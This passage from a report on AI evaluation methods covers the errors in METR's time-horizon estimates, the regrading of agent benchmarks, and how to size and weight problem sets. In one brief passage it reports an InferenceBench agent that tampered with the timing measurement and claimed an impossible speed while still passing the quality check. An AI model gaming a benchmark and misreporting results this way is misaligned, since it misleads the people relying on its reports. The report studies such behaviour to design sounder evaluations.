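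An error in METR's own method had a similar effect until March 3, 2026. The fitting program included a term that penalised steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat. Correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

### Errors in the human times

Errors in the task lengths also affect the horizon. METR compared different people's times on the same task and found that about 80% were within a factor of three of the task's true length. It also compared its experts' estimates with times it measured later, and 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. Averaging several people's times reduces the error, but many long tasks have only an estimate.

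Because of random errors, the tasks that appear longest are more likely than others to have recorded times that are too high, so their true lengths tend to be shorter than they appear. A model that solves half of them then gets too long a horizon.

To estimate the size of this bias, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons changed, and extended the trend backwards to zero error. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out a 60% reduction or no reduction at all.

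A simpler check counted every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight hours. The horizons of recent models fell by only 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few tasks with wildly overestimated lengths can't be the main reason the horizons were so high.

By May 2026, models had exceeded what the suite could measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on May 8, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. Models with true horizons of 20 and 40 hours would both solve most of the suite, leaving METR only a handful of tasks to tell them apart.

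### The cost of more tasks

The obvious remedy is to add long tasks, but they take a lot of work to build. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take skilled people about 160 hours, and some of those attempts will fail. Each task also has to be self-contained, hard to split into independent parts and possible to mark automatically. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them at once. Cotra expected her colleagues to struggle to write new, similar tasks that were long enough for the models of 2026.

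Measuring reliability also requires more short tasks. A company may want to know how long a task can be before a model fails 1% of the time, not half the time. The curve gives an estimate, but it depends almost entirely on the slope. For Opus 4.6, the two fits in the previous table give 99% horizons of about 20 seconds and five and a half minutes.

Measuring 99% reliability directly would take hundreds of varied tasks at each length. To show with 95% confidence that its success rate is at least 99%, a model would have to solve about 298 independent tasks without a failure, because a model with a true rate of 99% would have a 5% chance of doing so. METR has fewer tasks than that at all lengths combined.

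The tasks would also have to be nearly free of faults. If 2% of the tasks at every length had broken tests, a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero. METR therefore reports only the 50% and 80% horizons. Since these have followed similar trends, METR expects the true horizons at higher reliability to follow them too.

### Why the trend is steadier than the estimates

METR's best-known claim is about how fast horizons grow, and most of the problems above affect the growth rate less than they affect a single horizon. If the horizon rises from h₁ to h₂ in a certain time, then

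doubling time = time elapsed × ln 2 / ln(h₂/h₁)

An error that scales all of METR's human times equally doesn't change the doubling time, because the ratio between horizons stays the same. Suppose the best horizon rises from 2 to 16 hours in a year, doubling every four months. If the human times are all twice as long as they should be, the true horizons are 1 and 8 hours, and the doubling time is still four months.

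*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the trend in November by accounting for failed human attempts, the uncertainty from having few attempts, and the tasks for which METR had only an estimate. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

Individual time horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because METR's standard method averages only the times of people who succeed.

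The doubling time is more sensitive to errors that grow with task length. In the example above, if the 2-hour horizon is correct but the 16-hour one should be 8 hours, there were only two doublings in the year, so the doubling time is six months. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, a bias the public data can't rule out. Those people would finish the harder tasks faster than the people who did the easier ones would have, so long tasks would look too short, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

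METR changed its task suite in January 2026, which provided another test of the trend. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days with both the old and the new tasks. The two results are not fully independent, because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of testing them on the new suite. Those estimates set the early end of the trend in both versions.

A steady trend also doesn't guarantee good forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra extended the past trend to a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, then raised her forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. By early March, METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had convinced her that 24 hours was much too low.

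### A flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that doubling a task's human time always makes it harder for models by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve f, called a spline, that can rise steeply in some places and stay almost level in others:

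ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Each model has its own ability α, but all models share the slope β and the curve f. The curve therefore converts human time into difficulty for AI.

Over most of the range, f is close to a straight line, as METR assumes, but between 2 and 30 minutes it is nearly flat. Tasks that take a person half an hour were on average hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take two minutes. The study doesn't establish why, but the kinds of task in METR's suite may change with length, so that the longer tasks in this range happen to suit models better.

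A model needs to improve much less to go from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows these tenfold increases as equal steps. As an invented example, suppose difficulty rises by 0.1 units over the first jump and by 1 unit over the second. The improvement that takes one model from 3 minutes to 30 would then take another from 30 minutes to only about 38.

To test whether the spline fits better, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. They compared two versions of the spline against a common-slope version of METR's formula, which usually predicts better than the standard one. Both spline versions predicted more accurately on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and some of the new estimates for these models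 fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models the curves nearly coincide, so the study changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest values.

Nguyen and Fithian also rescaled their ability scores α and plotted them in place of the horizons. The result was almost identical to METR's chart (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), so METR's values may be a good measure of relative ability even in the range where converting them into minutes is misleading.

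METR's formula assumes that a model's repeated attempts at the same task are independent. If they were, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all passes or all failures, but 83% are. A model's first attempt at a task usually predicts the others, so eight attempts at one task yield far less information than testing the model on eight different tasks, and repetition can't make up for the small number of long tasks.

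Difficulty also may not keep rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours. If it flattened again between, say, one and four weeks, a modest improvement would make horizons rise sharply, while a steep increase in difficulty over that range would make progress appear to stall.

### The November 2026 update

METR published a new task suite on November 20, 2026, with an analysis by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, and tasks that are more open-ended. METR chose some of the new tasks because they require judgment and resemble parts of AI research.

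Time horizons have kept growing on tasks that a program can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with less than fourfold at the long-run doubling time of 196 days, which covers models since 2019.

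Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. In one task, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The earlier suites could not have detected this weakness because they contained only tasks with clear criteria that a program could check.

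The update at least partly closes the gap in task length. On the old suite, METR could not reliably place any model above 16 hours, and now it can compare models on tasks of a week or more. The update also adds tasks that require judgment, which the old suite lacked. Faisal reports that there are few of them, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve on such tasks.

Most human times in the new suite are estimates rather than measurements, up from 29% in the earlier suite. If the new estimates are as rough as the old ones, 80% of them are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at 40 hours could easily take anywhere from 10 to 160. Errors in the same direction on most of the long tasks would affect the doubling time as well as the horizons. METR could check for this by timing people on even a small random sample of the week-long tasks.

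### Horizons on other kinds of work

A longer suite of the same kind can't show how models perform on different work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people it times are new to them. Much professional work depends on knowledge of a project or on other people, and is hard to check automatically. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automated tests score it. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

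Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using data OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. He estimated the same models' horizons on METR's scale from Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 and 9 minutes, so the estimates on METR's scale are roughly nine and six hours.

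Part of the difference may come from the method, since Naam compares extrapolated horizons with company data that use different definitions of tasks and success. The choice of curve also affects an 80% horizon, but it changed the result for Opus 4.6 by only a factor of two, far less than the 33-fold gap. The direction of the gap is credible because OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on those in METR's original suite.

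Time horizons can also understate what agents can do. Cotra points to agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or converted a large game to run on another system. These projects would take a person weeks or months, far longer than the time horizons measured then, but their goals were unusually well specified.

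## Eight agent benchmarks rescored: missing hard problems or coarse grading

Dong and colleagues argue that when the best models bunch together at the top of a benchmark, the cause is often coarse grading rather than a lack of hard problems. Designers usually respond by adding harder problems, but most agent benchmarks record only whether a run passed or failed, which hides differences in quality between passing runs. To test their argument, the team rescored published runs from eight benchmarks.

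Three of the eight benchmarks grade most tasks only as pass or fail: SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work at a command line) and OSWorld-Verified (work in desktop programs). The other five give each run a numerical score: ALE-Bench (optimisation contests), SWE-fficiency and AlgoTune (both making existing code faster), METR's time-horizon tasks, and MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions from Kaggle).

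### Gaps smaller than the tests' errors

On the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of September 1, 2026, 3.6 points separated the top ten agents. Dong and colleagues sort agents into tiers, starting a new tier only when an agent is significantly worse than the current tier's leader. All ten fall into one tier. With 500 tasks, the method would usually detect a gap of about 6 points, but the largest gap between neighbours is 1.4.

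Errors in the tests make the ranking of agents even less certain. The team used the stricter tests from *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which reject 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches. That share varies between agents by about 2 points, while agents next to each other in the ranking are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

Stricter tests help identify a leading group. Among the top 30 agents, they cut the first tier from 23 agents to five. But they don't reliably order agents ranked next to each other. They reverse 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs, and deleting the same share of passes at random reverses about as many.

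Dong and colleagues deny that the benchmark has run out of tasks, since the top ten agents scored only 76% to 80%. That is true for the agents on this leaderboard, but Claude Opus 5 solved 97% in Vals AI's tests, leaving 15 tasks on which a stronger model could do better.

### Contest scores and the median human

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) shows a different fault, a pass mark that strong models have surpassed. It collects 40 AtCoder contests in which no one knows the best possible answer. In one, a program chooses delivery requests and plans a route, and a shorter route scores higher. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 averaged a contest performance of 1044 with one attempt per problem, below the human average of 1260.

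Models have since improved so much that nearly half of the runs Dong and colleagues rescored beat the median human contestant. If matching that contestant counts as a pass, five models pass 39 of the 40 problems and the top ten form one tier. The models' contest scores separate the same ten into three tiers, but with only 40 problems, the evidence is firm for just two tiers.

### The clipped log-ratio score

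Dong and colleagues propose a score that keeps rising after a run beats the reference solution. For a task about speed, a program that gives wrong results scores 0, and any other program scores

s = log(baseline time / program's time) / log(baseline time / reference time)

Values below 0 become 0, and values above 3 become 3. The table compares three ways of grading a correct program in an example where the baseline program takes 64 seconds and the reference takes 16. The linear score is 0 at the baseline's speed and 1 at the reference's, and it rises linearly with speed.

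| Program's time | Pass/fail | Linear score | Clipped log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 s | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 16 s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 s | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 s | 1 | 21 | 3 |
| 0.25 s | 1 | 85 | 3 |

Each fourfold speedup adds one point, up to the limit. The logarithm follows from requiring that the score not depend on the unit of measurement and that successive improvements add up, so that halving the time twice earns twice as much as halving it once. With a linear score, a few tasks can dominate the average. On ALE-Bench, the top 5% of tasks accounted for 79% of the linear score but only 11% of the log-ratio score.

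The limit of 3 is a convention, but some limit is necessary. In one SWE-fficiency task, the expert made the code only 0.1% faster. Without a limit, a program that doubled the speed would score about 690.

The choice of reference also affects how much a task counts. If the reference in the example took 32 seconds instead of 16, the four-second program would score 3 instead of 2. A designer who uses weak references for one kind of problem gives that kind extra weight, much as if the benchmark had more of those problems. Dong and colleagues therefore call for references close to the best known solution.

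### Where the new score separates models

Rescoring clearly helped on one benchmark and helped slightly on another. The table shows how many tiers the top ten models form on each benchmark. SWE-fficiency tested only seven models, so its count covers those seven.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers with pass/fail | Tiers with the new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 3 |
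| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 |
| METR | 3.7% | 3 | – |

METR's published scores are capped at the reference, so the team could not apply the new score there. On MLE-bench, pass/fail scoring already separated the models, and a few extreme results made the graded score noisier.

A graded score can even be worse than pass/fail at separating models. In *SWE-fficiency*, Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) divide a model's speedup by the expert's, so a model that makes code 1.2 times as fast where the expert made it 5 times as fast scores 0.24. They chose this ratio partly because it lets models score above the expert. But they combine the tasks with a harmonic mean, which low values dominate. A model that matches the expert on nine tasks and scores 0.01 on a tenth gets an average of 0.09. This official score puts all seven models in one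 tier, whereas pass/fail separates them into four.

Dong and colleagues also used ALE-Bench to test the effect of raising the pass mark. They compared 46 models released by the end of 2025 with 95 later ones.

| Grading rule | Tiers among the later top ten | Earlier models that score zero on everything |
|---|---|---|
| Match the median human | 1 | 9% |
| Match the contest winner | 2 | 89% |
| One mark per problem, which half the earlier models reach | 1 | 4% |
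| Six marks per problem | 3 | 0% |
| Clipped log-ratio | 3 | 0% |

Using several pass marks suits both weak and strong models, whereas a single mark suits only one of those groups. The experiment added no problems, so it is weaker evidence against adding harder ones than it may seem. Six marks on one problem work much like six problems of increasing difficulty, so a benchmark with enough easy, medium and hard problems can do the same with pass/fail grading.

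### Speed and accuracy that the tests discard

Some pass/fail tests measure a useful number and then discard it. In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query but records only whether the time met a threshold.

Dong and colleagues changed the tests for 13 such tasks to also print the number, then ran four models three times on each. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass/fail. On a task about investment portfolios, all their runs passed, but Opus's median program was 10.9 times as fast as the original, while the others' were only 1.3 times as fast. On a task about reconstructing an AI model, median errors ranged from 0.016 to 0.60, a 37-fold difference.

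These large differences are on individual tasks, and the leading model can vary by task. Across all 13 tasks, the numbers separated four of the six pairs of models, while pass/fail separated three. The additional pair was Opus and Gemini, whose difference disappeared when the team compared only passing runs. Three runs per task are too few to settle the overall order.

### ENAMEL: HumanEval graded by speed

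An earlier study shows that grading can change a problem's difficulty. *How Efficient Is LLM-Generated Code?* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presents ENAMEL, a benchmark that uses 142 of HumanEval's 164 problems, for which an expert wrote fast reference solutions. ENAMEL runs correct programs on three levels of larger inputs under a strict time limit and deducts credit if they are slower than the reference.

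One problem is to compute the nth Fibonacci number, where each number is the sum of the two before it. A simple program that repeatedly recomputes earlier numbers is correct but far too slow for large n. Dynamic programming passes the first level, with n up to 30, but the higher levels, with n up to 10,000, need a faster method. Although all three programs count as correct under pass@1, the simple one gets no credit for efficiency and the dynamic programming one gets about 0.3 out of 1.

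Another problem is to count the capital vowels at even positions in a string. The models' average pass rate was 50%, but their average efficiency score was 0.03, because the fastest Python solution uses a built-in function in an unusual way. The problem is therefore of medium difficulty when scored by pass rate but very hard when scored by efficiency.

Scoring efficiency can also change the ranking. GPT-4 passed 83.1% of the problems and GPT-4 Turbo 79.6%, but Turbo had the higher efficiency score, 0.470 to 0.454. HumanEval's own reference solutions score only 0.455, so these scores don't prove that the models were unusually bad at writing fast code. For some models, Qiu and colleagues also reused programs written for a benchmark that measured only correctness.

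Larger inputs can also change the type of algorithm a problem needs. One HumanEval problem is to count how often the digit 7 appears in the multiples of 11 or 13 below n. A loop works for small n, but the expert's solution for large n uses dynamic programming, which HumanEval barely tests. ENAMEL creates this effect by adding new inputs, so its method is closer to writing new problems than to regrading old runs.

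Newer models' correct code is still not always fast. In *PerfArena*, 12 of 13 models passed more than 90% of their attempts at LeetCode problems, but the slowest model's correct programs took 1.6 times as long to run as the fastest's. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the fastest code in Python and PHP, and GPT-6 Astra did in the other five languages. In *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-science code, Kimi-K2.5 had the lowest pass rate of the frontier models, at 40.2%, but the highest efficiency score on the tasks it solved.

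Grading by speed can change the mix of problems. Of the 1,973 LeetCode problems considered for *PerfArena*, only 886 had differences in running time large enough to measure reliably. Of these, 864 were free to use, and 17% of those were easy, compared with 26% in Arefin's LeetCode collection.

### Tasks with nothing to measure

Most tasks in agent benchmarks have no such number. A bug fix, for example, either restores the right behaviour or doesn't, so the log-ratio can't be calculated. Dong and colleagues found such a number in 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, but in none of the 30 they sampled from SWE-bench Verified, the 30 from OSWorld-Verified or the 20 from τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. With samples this small, the true shares in those three benchmarks could still be as high as 10% to 15%.

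Designers can give partial credit instead. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) grades each of 100 software tasks on weighted criteria, typically about ten. A change that lacks an essential property can't score above a limit such as 0.60, and certain violations, such as editing the project's own tests, reduce the score to zero. Four of the seven models fully completed only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs. With partial credit, those four scored between 32.2% and 40.0%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly ahead of the other three.

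This kind of credit helps when most runs fail, but no run can score higher than a complete solution. This credit also didn't separate the two leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 (67.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (63.7%).

Opus, Astra, Gemini and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored within 0.9 points of one another on DeepSWE, which grades pass/fail, but their scores span 34.8 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE. They would still span 23.6 points if only complete solutions counted, so most of the wider spread probably comes from the new tasks, which the team chose to be difficult for current models. Differences in the agents' tools may also have contributed.

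A change that is 80% complete may be useless until someone finishes it, so partial credit doesn't always reflect what users need. The benchmark *sudo L7* (2026) also calculates a graded score, but its leaderboard counts only attempts that meet every essential criterion.

A score without an upper limit also gives agents more to gain from cheating. In *InferenceBench* (2026), agents speed up the software that runs a language model. One agent tampered with the measurement and reported an impossible 118 million tokens per second. It still passed the quality check, with 122 correct answers against a required minimum of 121.6. The clipped log-ratio limits the gain from such tampering to 3 points on one task, but only a better check can eliminate that gain.

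### When to regrade and when to add problems

Changing the grading rule cannot make a benchmark measure skills that none of its problems test. ALE-Bench's contest scores can rank models very finely on optimisation, but they contain no evidence about repairing bugs. HumanEval has no problems on networking or databases, even when solutions are graded by speed. If a benchmark is meant to cover such work, its designer has to add problems that test it.

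New problems are also necessary when the leading models solve nearly everything and answers are graded only as right or wrong. The strongest systems are close to that point on *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, though smaller and cheaper ones still score between 87.2% and 97.5%.

Simply adding more of the same problems is inefficient. Liu and colleagues calculate how many tasks a comparison needs from the tasks on which two agents disagree. If d is the share of such tasks, and u is one agent's lead on them as a fraction of their number, then

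tasks needed ≈ 3.84 / (d × u²)

Suppose two agents disagree on 54 of 500 tasks, and one solves 28 of those while the other solves 26. Then d is 0.108 and u is 2/54, so separating them would take about 26,000 similar tasks. If their disagreements on new tasks split 60 to 40 instead, u would be 0.2 and about 900 tasks would be enough. Harder problems help separate the agents only if one agent does consistently better on them.

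| What the results look like | What to change |
|---|---|
| Leading models pass, but a measurable outcome differs | Grade that outcome |
| Most runs fail after doing part of the work | Add partial credit or easier problems |
| Leading models solve nearly everything, with nothing left to measure | Add harder problems |
| A relevant kind of problem is missing | Add problems of that kind |
| Tests accept wrong programs or reject correct ones | Repair the tests first |

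Trying a graded score first takes little work or money where a test already calculates a number. Dong and colleagues needed only one or two extra lines of code per task to print that number, and their 156 new runs cost about $115.

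## How to build a problem set that supports its claims

The designer should decide what the set must contain before collecting any problems, because a better grading rule can't supply evidence about problems that the benchmark lacks. One procedure, from education and survey statistics, is to state the claim, divide the target population into cells, fill them, choose their weights and calculate how many problems each cell needs.

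### State the claim and the target population

Claiming that a model solves 70% of these 500 problems is different from claiming that it solves 70% of problems like them. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. In a claim about the 500 problems alone, the only chance error comes from the model's randomness, and repeated attempts can reduce it almost to zero. A claim about similar problems has a further error from the choice of problems, which repeated attempts can't remove. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark but not on the wider population of problems, according to *New Report*, a summary by NIST, the US standards agency that published the work.

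Most readers want to know about the wider population of problems, so the designer has to describe it precisely enough to tell whether a given problem belongs. "Algorithm problems that arise in a delivery company's route-planning software, solved in Python at the first attempt" is specific enough, while "programming" is too vague. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) also recommends stating what the benchmark leaves out and measuring each component of a broad ability separately.

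### Draw up a table of cells

Designers of school and university exams divide up the subject before they write questions. They use a grid, called a table of specifications or a test blueprint, to set each cell's share of the exam. The rows are usually topics, and the columns are levels of skill or difficulty. In a coding benchmark, the rows can be algorithm types and the columns difficulty bands. The invented table below shows each cell's share of the target population for the delivery company.

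| Algorithm type | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph search | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Data structures | 25% | 5% | 30% |
| Dynamic programming | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| All | 65% | 35% | 100% |

The designer also needs a rule for classifying problems that combine techniques, as well as evidence to support the difficulty bands. Difficulty labels from the problem writers may not be enough. NIST found only a weak relationship between such labels and the results of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

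### Fill the cells at random

Within each cell, the designer should draw problems at random from as large a pool as possible. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested the effect of uneven sampling on about 68,000 chatbot responses that users had rated from 1 to 100. They made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as the others. The average rating was biased, and larger samples didn't remove the bias. The 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

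Quality checks can introduce a similar bias. The review that produced SWE-bench Verified rejected most of the long tasks, which made the benchmark easier. To avoid this, a designer can replace each rejected problem with another from the same cell.

### Choose the weights

The two audits of HumanEval and MBPP showed that equal weights work well for comparing cells and usage weights for making an overall estimate. A designer can also concentrate problems in the cells where current models fail, which leaves the most room for improvement.

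*DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Microsoft, combines elements of all three approaches. The team started from records of more than a billion code completions, in which a tool suggests code and the programmer accepts, edits or rejects it. They drew a sample of 50,000, deliberately including extra cases that programmers had often rejected or heavily edited. Three researchers labelled 3,000 of these and grouped them into six categories, such as using a library correctly or continuing a pattern. Language models then wrote new problems for each category, and people reviewed them.

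The set has 50 problems for each combination of six languages and six categories, or 1,800 in total. Kumarappan and colleagues describe it as a diagnostic benchmark, not a proportional sample. They drew the categories from a sample of usage data enriched with difficult cases and weighted them equally, so the best model's pass rate of 43.5% does not estimate how often code completion works in practice.

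Choosing problems that current models fail can also favour some models over others. Suppose models X and Y each solve 600 of 1,000 problems, and 400 of those are the same. If the designer keeps only the 400 problems that X fails, Y solves 200 of them and scores 50% while X scores zero, even though they tied on the full pool. A future model that shares X's weaknesses would also be at a disadvantage. Filtering with several unrelated models reduces this bias, and including an unfiltered random sample alongside the hard set would show how much remains.

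A designer can put the same number of problems in every cell, so that each pass rate is equally well supported, and then weight the cells by usage share when calculating the total. This avoids the problem in the knowledge-units study, where proportional shares would have left rare concepts with almost no tasks.

### Calculate the number of problems

Rearranging the standard-error formula gives the number of problems a cell needs for a margin of error m:

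n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For a pass rate of 50% and a margin of 10 points, n is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96. The designer doesn't know the pass rates in advance, and 50% is the safest assumption because it requires the most problems. At a pass rate of 90%, 35 problems would be enough. The table shows the totals for a grid like Jha and Jha's, with seven algorithm types and three bands.

| Margin of error in each cell | Problems per cell | Problems in 21 cells |
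|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 384 | 8,064 |
| 10 points | 96 | 2,016 |
| 15 points | 43 | 903 |
| 20 points | 24 | 504 |

Even the collection that Jha and Jha started from couldn't fill the grid with 96 problems per cell, since its smallest cell had only 72.

Comparing two models within a cell can take more. Miller gives a formula for the number of problems needed to detect a true difference δ 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none:

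n = 7.85 × (ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²) / K) / δ²

Here ω² measures how much the gap between the models' true success rates varies from problem to problem, σ_A² and σ_B² measure the randomness of a single attempt by each model, and K is the number of attempts per problem. In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9 and each σ² is 1/6. With those values, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 350 problems with one attempt each, or about 115 with ten attempts each. Repeated attempts therefore help when suitable problems are scarce, but this example would still need at least about 87 problems, however many attempts each model made.

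Both formulas assume that the problems are independent, but results on variants of one problem, or on repairs to one repository, tend to be correlated. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test with several questions per text. If problems come in groups of g and results within a group have a correlation of r, the designer needs 1 + (g − 1)r times as many problems. For groups of four with a correlation of 0.5, the number needed rises from 96 to 240.

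### Manage with fewer problems

Few designers can write or collect 2,000 good problems, and agent tasks are especially expensive. The simplest remedy is to use fewer cells. With three algorithm types and three difficulty bands, a benchmark needs 864 problems for the same 10-point margin.

Another option is to keep all 21 cells but make claims only about whole types and whole bands. With 32 problems per cell, or 672 in total, each type has 96 problems and each band has 224. The margin is 10 points for a type and 6.5 for a band. A single cell would have a margin of 17 points, so the designer would publish single-cell results only as hints about what to test next.

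Designers can also divide a fixed number of problems unequally between difficulty levels. Suppose 80% of the target population is easy and 20% is hard, and a model solves 95% of the easy problems and 40% of the hard ones. The table compares three ways of dividing 200 problems. In each case, the designer weights the easy and hard scores 80/20 to calculate the total.

| Easy / hard problems | Margin on the total | Margin on easy | Margin on hard |
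|---|---|---|---|
| 160 / 40 (proportional) | 4.1 points | 3.4 points | 15.2 points |
| 128 / 72 (best for the total) | 3.8 points | 3.8 points | 11.3 points |
| 100 / 100 (equal) | 3.9 points | 4.3 points | 9.6 points |

The total score is most precise when the number of problems in each cell is proportional to wᵢ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), the cell's weight times the standard deviation of its results. An equal split makes the total nearly as precise and the hard band's score much more precise. The best split also changes as models improve, so equal numbers are a sensible default for a benchmark meant to be used for several years.

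### Let sparse cells borrow strength

A hierarchical model treats the cells as related. A model's results on easy graph problems and on hard problems of other types say something about how it will do on hard graph problems, so a sparse cell can borrow information from the others. Kawano and colleagues use a method that survey statisticians developed for small districts with few respondents:

estimate = γ × (the cell's own pass rate) + (1 − γ) × (the rate predicted from other data)

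γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here d is the squared standard error of the cell's own pass rate, and σ² measures how far cells typically differ from their predictions. Suppose a model solves 3 of 15 problems in a cell, the prediction is 35%, and the typical difference is 10 points. Then d is 0.0107, σ² is 0.01 and γ is 0.48, so the estimate is about 28%. If the model had solved the same 20% of 96 problems, γ would be 0.86 and the estimate 22%.

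The gain depends on the quality of the prediction. Kawano and colleagues tested the method on 9,324 questions of 34 types, none of them about programming, for which they already had all the answers from Microsoft's model Phi-4. They sampled 10% of the questions, about 27 per type. When they estimated each type's score from its own sample alone, the typical error was 8.2 points. Pulling the estimates towards a common average barely helped. Adding earlier models' success rates on each question and the grouping of types into five benchmarks reduced the error to 5.9 points. Without that information, they would have needed nearly twice as many questions for the same precision.

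Borrowing makes an exceptional cell look more ordinary than it is. If a model is unusually bad at hard graph problems, an estimate from a small sample will be pulled toward the prediction and show only part of the weakness. A benchmark meant to discover unexpected weaknesses therefore needs enough problems in each cell to rely little on borrowing.

### Choose problems that separate models

Item response theory, which appeared in the first section with one number per problem, can also help a designer choose problems. The two-parameter version adds a discrimination a, which measures how sharply a problem separates stronger models from weaker ones:

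p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

As before, θ is the model's ability and β the problem's difficulty. (METR's time-horizon curve has a similar form, but its slope belongs to the model, not the problem.) One result provides this much information about ability:

information = a² p(1 − p)

| Gap between ability and difficulty | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
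| 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

A highly discriminating problem provides a lot of information about models near its level and almost none about the rest. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With 25 problems whose difficulty matches the model's ability, the standard error is 0.4 if each problem's discrimination (a) is 1, and 0.2 if it is 2.

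*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that chooses problems during the test, because the best problems depend on the model. The program picks the problem that is most informative at its current estimate of the model's ability, records whether the model solves it, updates the estimate and repeats. Problems get harder after a success and easier after a failure. The test can stop once the standard error of the estimate is small enough. In one example, this took about 20 questions for an early version of a model and more than 80 for a version from midway through its training.

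Hofmann and colleagues calculated each question's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 models, then tested the method on versions of six other models saved during training. They checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that measures the same ability. With 10 questions per benchmark, the average error was 20.0 places for the percentage correct on random questions, 14.1 for an ability estimate from random questions and 10.1 for an ability estimate from adaptively selected questions. With 500 questions, the three errors were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, so the method mainly helps when only a few questions can be run. Adaptive selection also picked fewer faulty questions, which tend to discriminate badly. A random set of 100 questions from the knowledge test MMLU contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

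However, the selection rule does not account for the table of cells, so an adaptive test may contain no graph problems if they discriminate less well than others. The designer can prevent this by fixing the number of problems of each type and adapting only the difficulty.

The method also depends on the models used to calibrate it. Problems that none of them solved all look equally difficult. A stronger new model quickly reaches those problems, and the test then has no good basis for choosing among them. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend regular recalibration. Kawano and colleagues cite similar evidence about fixed subsets chosen using earlier models' results. Once the new model was more accurate than the earlier ones, no selection method consistently beat averaging the scores on a random subset.

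### One scale for many benchmarks

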